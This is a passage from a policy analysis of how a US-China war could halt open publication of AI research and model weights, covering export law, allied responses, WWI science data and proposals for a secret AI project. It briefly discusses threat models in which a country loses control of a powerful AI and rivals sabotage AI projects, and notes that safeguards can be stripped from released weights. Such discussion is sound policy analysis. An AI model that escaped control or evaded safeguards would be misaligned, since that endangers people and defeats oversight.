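Washington could do the most damage by withholding chips. American companies design most of the chips that third-country labs train on, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, so a war over Taiwan could stop deliveries without any order from Washington. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that the chips, cloud services and frontier models usually stay under American control even when a local company builds and runs the data centre. Europe has little computing capacity of its own to fall back on. CFG estimates that the EU has 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%.

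American export law can also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for a foreign-made item if it was made with certain American technology or equipment. In 2020 BIS used this rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

The January 2025 rule on model weights applied the same idea to AI. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it covered the weights of advanced models trained abroad on controlled American hardware, unless the developer published them. CSIS expected this exemption to encourage other countries to release models openly to avoid American control. The Commerce Department said it made the exemption because the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The open weight paradox*.

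BIS has since deleted the entry for weights. In a war it could restore the entry without the exemption, and Mistral would then need American permission to publish a model it had trained in France. A French court would be unlikely to enforce such a rule, but BIS could block chip exports to Mistral and the Treasury could bar Americans from doing business with it, and few companies would risk that to release one model.

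The US government could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a foreign model. This would hinder distribution more than prevent it, because labs can release models without a central website. In 2023 Mistral released some of its first models as torrents, which users copy from one another.

China can also put pressure on other countries, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign products containing small amounts of them would require a Chinese licence, though it suspended the rule a month later. But China would have little reason to stop a French company from publishing weights that Chinese laboratories could download. It would be more likely to punish a country for joining an American embargo.

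### What European law exempts

In peacetime, EU export law does not stop Mistral from publishing. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export listed items that have both civilian and military uses. Posting listed software or technology where people outside the EU can download it counts as an export. But the European Commission's 2025 version of the list has no entry for model weights. The regulation also exempts technology that is already available without restrictions on passing it on ("in the public domain") and basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and without a specific practical aim. Britain, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea have similar exemptions.

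These exemptions are narrower than they sound. A method does not enter the public domain until someone publishes it, so the first publication of a listed technology may need a licence. Dutch officials took this view in 2012, when the virologist Ron Fouchier wanted to publish experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and got it. A court agreed in 2013 that he had needed one, partly because the work had a practical aim, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. Much of machine learning also has a practical aim, so if the EU listed a training method, researchers who improved it could not safely assume that their work was basic research.

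Member states can add their own restrictions. Article 9 of the regulation lets a government ban the export of unlisted items, or require a licence, for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used this power in 2023, after long American pressure, to control exports of some chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML. The EU treaties also leave national security to each state, so France could classify research it paid for. Authors could go to court, but European judges are more willing than American ones to let a government block publication in advance.

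France could therefore block a release within days, and it might well see the model before its release. Mistral gave state authorities and selected partners access to Large 4, with relaxed safeguards, about three weeks before it published the weights.

### How other countries reacted in June 2026

The American order against Anthropic showed how allies react to losing access. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* also quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, who called the order a "wake-up call". Few hospitals can have come to rely on the models, which had been out for only three days. Washington's failure to exempt its allies was the more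 lasting concern.

AI developers used the order in their marketing. A Lawfare article describes three launches as responses to it. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Training a large model takes longer than a day or two, so at least the first two must have been nearly ready before the order. Both relied on Chinese weights, and four months later Beijing proposed requiring licenses to export such models.

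Some of the policies linked to the order also came before it. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI, cloud services and open source, earlier that June. Canada published a strategy promising more choice of AI tools in the week of the order. CEPA, another think tank, reported in *AI confusion* that European start-ups were moving to Chinese models, but mainly because they were cheap and nearly as capable. CFG warns that Europeans who do this are exchanging one dependence for another.

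The order seems to have strengthened an already popular argument. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held five days later, reports that foreigners worried more about an American "kill switch" than about the danger the order was supposed to prevent. It finds that governments seeking "AI sovereignty" want guaranteed access to foreign models and a fallback of their own, but mostly do not expect to become self-sufficient. Many of their projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

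Beijing's export proposal in October raised the same worry about Chinese models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry. The draft still allowed open releases, but within five months developers elsewhere had seen Washington cut off access to a closed model and Beijing propose a licensing system for open ones.

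### Reasons to stay open

Mistral already sells protection against this risk. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models. But a bank needs only its own copy of the weights, which Mistral could supply under a private contract. Mistral therefore has a clearer commercial reason to give customers the weights than to publish them.

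Public release also attracts outside developers, who build tools for the model, and researchers who want others to use their work. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and in a war the company could offer jobs to foreigners whom American labs had to dismiss. France would also gain influence if other countries adopted its models. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for smaller powers than foreign closed ones, and after a freeze there would be few other suppliers of open models.

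These reasons would weaken if a release could plausibly help an enemy. Large 4 is good at finding security flaws, so its successor is the kind of model that Washington would ask France to withhold. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but users with the weights can often remove such safeguards.

### Treaty allies

America's treaty allies include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Britain and most of the EU. Their universities would probably keep publishing, since academic careers and much international cooperation depend on it, but they would publish fewer papers because of military recruitment and reviews of sensitive work. These countries have many of the AI researchers outside the United States and China, so their papers would be the most valuable open literature left.

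The best weights are less likely to remain open. Japan hosts large American forces and could be in the war from the first day, so it would have the same reasons as the United States to stop releases. South Korea might too. Britain and Canada would probably agree to an American request to stop, in the hope of getting access to closed American models. But Britain has learned to be wary of such bargains, because Congress ended British access to American nuclear research in 1946. All of these countries could keep releasing small models for their own languages without much American objection.

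France is the hardest case to predict. NATO's mutual defence clause covers attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic area, so a war confined to the western Pacific would not oblige France to fight. In 1939 the French physicist Joliot-Curie defeated a plan for secrecy among four countries by refusing to withhold his results. The French lab Mistral could similarly undermine a freeze on open weights by continuing to release its own.

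Suppose Mistral starts six months behind the best closed models and keeps releasing weights after every American and Chinese developer stops. If it improves as fast as the closed models, it overtakes Kimi, the best open-weight model of early December 2026, after about three months. A year into the freeze, the best open model is six months behind the best closed one, compared with fifteen months if nobody publishes. If a chip shortage halves Mistral's pace, it overtakes Kimi after six months and is a year behind at the end. The freeze alone would add twelve months to the lag, so Mistral could undo three quarters of that effect at full pace, but only a quarter at half pace. Its pace would depend largely on how many chips it could get, which would give Washington a strong motive to limit its supply.

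The effect would be smaller if France delayed Mistral's releases instead of blocking them. A six-month delay would leave open models about a year behind the most advanced models if Mistral otherwise kept pace. The French government might prefer a delay because it would meet part of the US request without ending Mistral's business.

### Partners outside the war

Singapore, India and the Gulf states work closely with the United States but have no mutual defence treaty with it. They would probably keep publishing papers, and models for Arabic or South-East Asian languages would be harmless enough to keep releasing. Washington could make chip deliveries conditional on keeping more capable models private.

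The Gulf states would probably accept, because their data centres would be worth little without American chips. One precedent is G42, the Emirati company that helped create K2-Think. It promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

India might be able to refuse US demands. According to Stanford FSI, countries can bargain best when they have something Washington wants, such as India's data. But a country may be able to threaten to withhold it only once, because the United States will then look for another supplier.

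Weights from these countries would help the field only modestly. Models built on a pre-war Qwen or Llama can improve with better training, but their developers would fall further behind unless they could train a new base model. Papers from these countries might be more useful, especially if Singapore became a place where Chinese and Western researchers could still meet.

### Neutral countries

Switzerland would probably keep publishing papers and weights, because it has a long tradition of neutrality and a government at war could not expect the Swiss to classify university research for it. But Switzerland would still need American chips, and it could come under pressure to join sanctions, as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Brazil might also keep publishing, although Rio's model is built on Qwen and would need a new base if Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen models.

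Neutral countries' models would do little to reduce the lag, but they could help researchers learn how models are trained. The developers of Apertus published enough for others to study how they built it, and a university testing a training method may learn more from that than from the weights of a stronger model whose training is secret.

Neutral and partner countries could achieve more by pooling their money and computers. Stanford FSI discusses this idea as a "third stack", a set of AI systems independent of both the United States and China. It warns that the countries would have to agree on common standards and buy together, and that Washington might try to break up the group by offering members separate deals. A war would give them a stronger reason to cooperate, but it would also make chips scarcer and those deals more tempting.

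## How much AI progress depends on shared research

Continued publication in neutral countries would help AI developers only if they still learned much from outsiders. Companies now withhold so much research that it is hard to measure how much they learn from each other, but economists have estimated what scientists lost in 1914, when World War I cut them off from each other within months.

### Scientists cut off in the First World War

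Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime partners until 1926. Germany had sent 70 delegates to the mathematicians' congress of 1912, but the organisers of the 1920 and 1924 congresses invited none.

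*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break to estimate how much scientists depend on new foreign research. It covers papers from 160 leading journals and follows 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%. Citations of the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so most scientists had probably not seen the new papers, rather than leaving them out for political reasons.

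Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations of the most influential papers were to work from countries on the other side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Although both groups lived through the same war in the same country, the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about a third relative to the biologists' after 1914.

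Losing access to the very best papers did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of enemy papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Output also fell by far more papers among the most productive scientists than among the others.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on technology by listing new words that scientists introduced in paper titles and searching for them in American patents granted 15 to 30 years later. One word was "magnetron", from a 1923 paper. Scientists who had relied on enemy research introduced fewer words that inventors later used. The drop was modest, but it fits Gross's finding that inventors followed up less on inventions kept secret for years.

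The war could have reduced these scientists' output in other ways. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. But scientists who had relied on research from friendly countries also seem to have published less, with a decline about half as large. This is harder to explain, because their journals arrived with much shorter delays. For the top 1% of papers, the difference between the two declines is not statistically clear. The cut-off scientists' relative output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. The isolation may have done lasting damage, or something else may have been holding those fields back. Because the study compares groups of scientists, it does not measure how much science as a whole slowed down.

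A fall of a third is probably an overestimate for AI, as long as researchers can download whatever the enemy still posts. If both governments classified papers, the situation would be closer to that of 1917.

### Bostrom on openness and incentives

Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* when Google, Facebook and Baidu still regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He thought a rule forcing every developer to share could speed up AI or slow it down. Researchers would waste less time repeating each other's work, but companies would have less reason to pay for research that rivals could use for free.

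Bostrom lists several reasons why companies would keep investing in research even if others could copy their ideas. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. A company also needs its own researchers to make use of what others publish, and it may own something, such as a large stock of computers, that a new idea makes more valuable. Bostrom thinks it is plausible that AI would progress faster if a single developer voluntarily became more open, but he expects slightly more openness to have a modest effect at most.

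A wartime ban on publication would be the opposite kind of rule. The main reason to think that secrecy could speed up research is the argument about incentives, which would have little force in a war because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret and the government would pay for much of the work.

Two of his other points matter more in wartime. Talented young researchers like to publish because it shows other employers what they can do, so it would be harder to recruit and keep them on a secret project. Secrecy also favours large groups. If every group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, a group twice as large as another is more than twice as likely to finish first.

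### Two ideas that Google published

A few exceptional papers have mattered a great deal in AI, as they did for the biochemists. According to an earlier estimate, better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find where that gain came from. They trained small models, leaving out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

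Most of the gain came from two larger changes. The first was the Transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017. The second was a 2022 finding by researchers at Google's DeepMind that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. On a scale that counts each doubling equally, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The figure is rough because they tested models with no more than 29 million parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones.

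If progress depends on a few ideas as important as the Transformer, a ban on publication might do little harm in most years but a great deal in a year when someone discovers one. Nobody would know in advance which year that would be. Other laboratories might rediscover the idea, as they did with reasoning models, but probably more slowly without a product on sale to give them clues.

### What companies no longer publish

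OpenAI used the Transformer to build the models behind ChatGPT. The Logic reports that companies began to rethink their openness after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Google changed its policy on releasing AI studies in 2023, partly because it worried that its papers had helped OpenAI, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Semafor reported that by February 2024, leading companies were asking staff to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

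Google DeepMind holds back strategically important papers for six months, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report cited in Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones, so rivals may have found a method themselves by the time the paper appears. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds, from the same report, that researchers had seen studies held back because they made Google's models look bad or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

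Conference papers show a similar trend. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with at least one company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had declined by 2024. The papers companies still submit may be essentially academic work by staff with university backgrounds. But companies may not have cut their publishing as much as this decline implies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that they are switching to cheaper and quicker ways of publishing. The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants academics to fill the gap by publishing more of their work openly.

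Under a wartime ban, the leading American companies would therefore lose access to fewer of each other's ideas than they would have in 2017. They would lose more ideas from China, where open-weight developers often explain their methods when they release a model. DeepSeek, for example, published a detailed paper on how it trained R1.

### Ideas compared with computing power

Computing power seems to matter more than ideas for the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with its training computation, release date and developer, to separate the effects of computing power, methods shared across the field and each company's own advantages.

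At the frontier, computing power explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. The computation used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Shared improvements in method reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

If secrecy had halved the rate of that shared progress, methods would have improved by a factor of about 2.7, and developers would have needed about 2.7 times as much computation to reach the same scores. A company increasing its computing power thousands of times over could have made up the difference, but a university could not. Mertens and colleagues also find that methods matter much more for small, efficient models, where shared progress and company secrets contributed about equally.

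These figures probably understate how much ideas contribute. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation, so Google's publication of it helped companies make good use of thousands of times more computing power. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. And a war could make ideas more important by making chips scarce. Mertens and colleagues expect progress to depend more on better methods if growth in computing power slows.

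Secrecy would hurt developers with small budgets most. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how such developers catch up with the frontier, assuming that everyone benefits from better methods. If companies kept those methods to themselves, catching up could become much slower, though it would not stop as long as the field shared some progress. This result applies to the long run, and a war might end well before then.

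### New staff and AI agents

People who change jobs now spread much of the knowledge that companies no longer publish. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. Jumper went to Anthropic. Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had been growing by roughly 97% a year. At that rate, about half the staff at any time joined within the past year, many presumably from other laboratories.

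Companies also hire university researchers who write good papers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers. The study estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as those ten years in with average citations. A wartime rule that tied researchers to their employers would stop these moves, so it might harm the leading companies more than a ban on papers would.

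A company with good AI agents can replace some outside ideas by having the agents try hundreds of variations on a training method, finding for itself what it might once have read in a paper. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a company can speed up while publishing little, although the finding does not show how much the agents contributed. Each experiment still uses computing time that a published result would have saved. Agents also make published work more valuable, because they can read every new paper and test the promising ones.

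AI agents at different companies may also tend to have the same ideas, because developers train them on much the same text. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately may be an example. If such cases are typical, each company loses less when the others don't share their research, but companies duplicate more of each other's work.

### An illustration with five labs

An example with invented numbers helps separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of pooling. Five labs each produce one unit of ideas a month. For any one lab, 40% of each other lab's ideas duplicate its own, so the other four produce 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 units a month that are new to it.

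If 30% of outside ideas reach each lab, through papers, products and people changing jobs, each lab has 1 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 1.72 units a month. If secrecy cuts that share to 5%, each lab has 1.12 units, about 35% less. If the government instead merges the labs into a secret project, and half of the ideas still circulate between its compartments, each lab has 2.2 units.

| Arrangement | Ideas that circulate | Units per lab each month |
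|---|---|---|
| Separate labs, fairly open | 30% | 1.72 |
| Separate labs, secret | 5% | 1.12 |
| Merged secret project | 50% | 2.2 |
| Merged secret project with 22% fewer staff | 50% | About 1.72 |
| Merged secret project with strict compartments | 20% | 1.48 |

Secrecy alone slows every lab. Any gain in speed comes from pooling the labs' work in one project. That gain disappears if the project loses about 22% of its staff or if internal secrecy keeps too many ideas from circulating. A project run like Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer let scientists discuss the whole design, might let more than half of the ideas circulate.

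If a government has already banned publication, however, the alternative to merging the labs is 1.12 units, so a merged project would come out ahead even if it lost almost half its staff. Officials who began with secrecy could easily conclude that the merger was a great success, when it had mostly repaired the damage done by the ban.

The example exaggerates the value of sharing in one respect, because it assumes that the other four labs never duplicate each other's ideas. If they also duplicate ideas at the 40% rate, the merged project can lose only about 15% of its staff without falling behind. The example also leaves out a benefit of merging: managers could move people off duplicated work. They might keep some duplication, since two teams attempting the same problem are more likely to solve it than one.

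AI agents could reduce the effects of both secrecy and merging. If they raised duplication between labs from 40% to 70%, each lab would lose 22% of its ideas to secrecy instead of 35%, and merging would add 18% instead of 28%.

Losing ideas would also slow progress by less than the share of ideas lost. If ideas account for only 10% to 20% of performance at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues' figures imply, a lab that lost 35% of its ideas would slow down by perhaps 4% to 7%.

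### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all kinds of mental work. The commission wanted long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating for the goods they need. It did not ask the companies to merge or share their methods, so its programme would have added computing power without pooling ideas. If Mertens and colleagues are right, the computing power may be more useful than the pooling. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in essays published the same year, predicted something closer to a merger, with the leading researchers moving to a secure site.

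*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would not let such a project finish. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. A country that lost control of a very powerful AI would put every other country in danger, and one that kept control could dominate them. Either way, rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

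Their objection is strongest in peacetime, when a declared race for dominance might provoke an attack that would not otherwise happen. The objection also depends on rivals being able to find and damage the project. Large data centres are easy to find, but a cyberattack can fail, and bombing a site in the United States would risk nuclear war. That risk might make China hesitate, and Washington might count on that hesitation.

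Once a war had begun, there would be less reason to worry about provoking China, which might be attacking American data centres anyway. The risk of sabotage would then be a reason not to concentrate all the work in one place. In the five-lab example, an attack that stopped the merged project for about eleven weeks would cancel the project's gain over openness for a year. The same attack on one of five separate labs would leave four working. The government could reduce the risk by letting the labs share results while keeping their data centres apart, but the connections between them would give spies more ways in.

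Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States compete by making more chips at home and making immigration easier for AI scientists. A secret project would make it much harder to recruit those scientists, because few foreigners could get a security clearance. In the five-lab example, the gain from merging would disappear if more than about a fifth of a lab's researchers could not get one. The Manhattan Project employed refugees from enemy countries, including Fermi and Bethe, but it also let in Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union. An AI project that made similar exceptions for Chinese researchers would keep more of its staff but run a greater risk of espionage.
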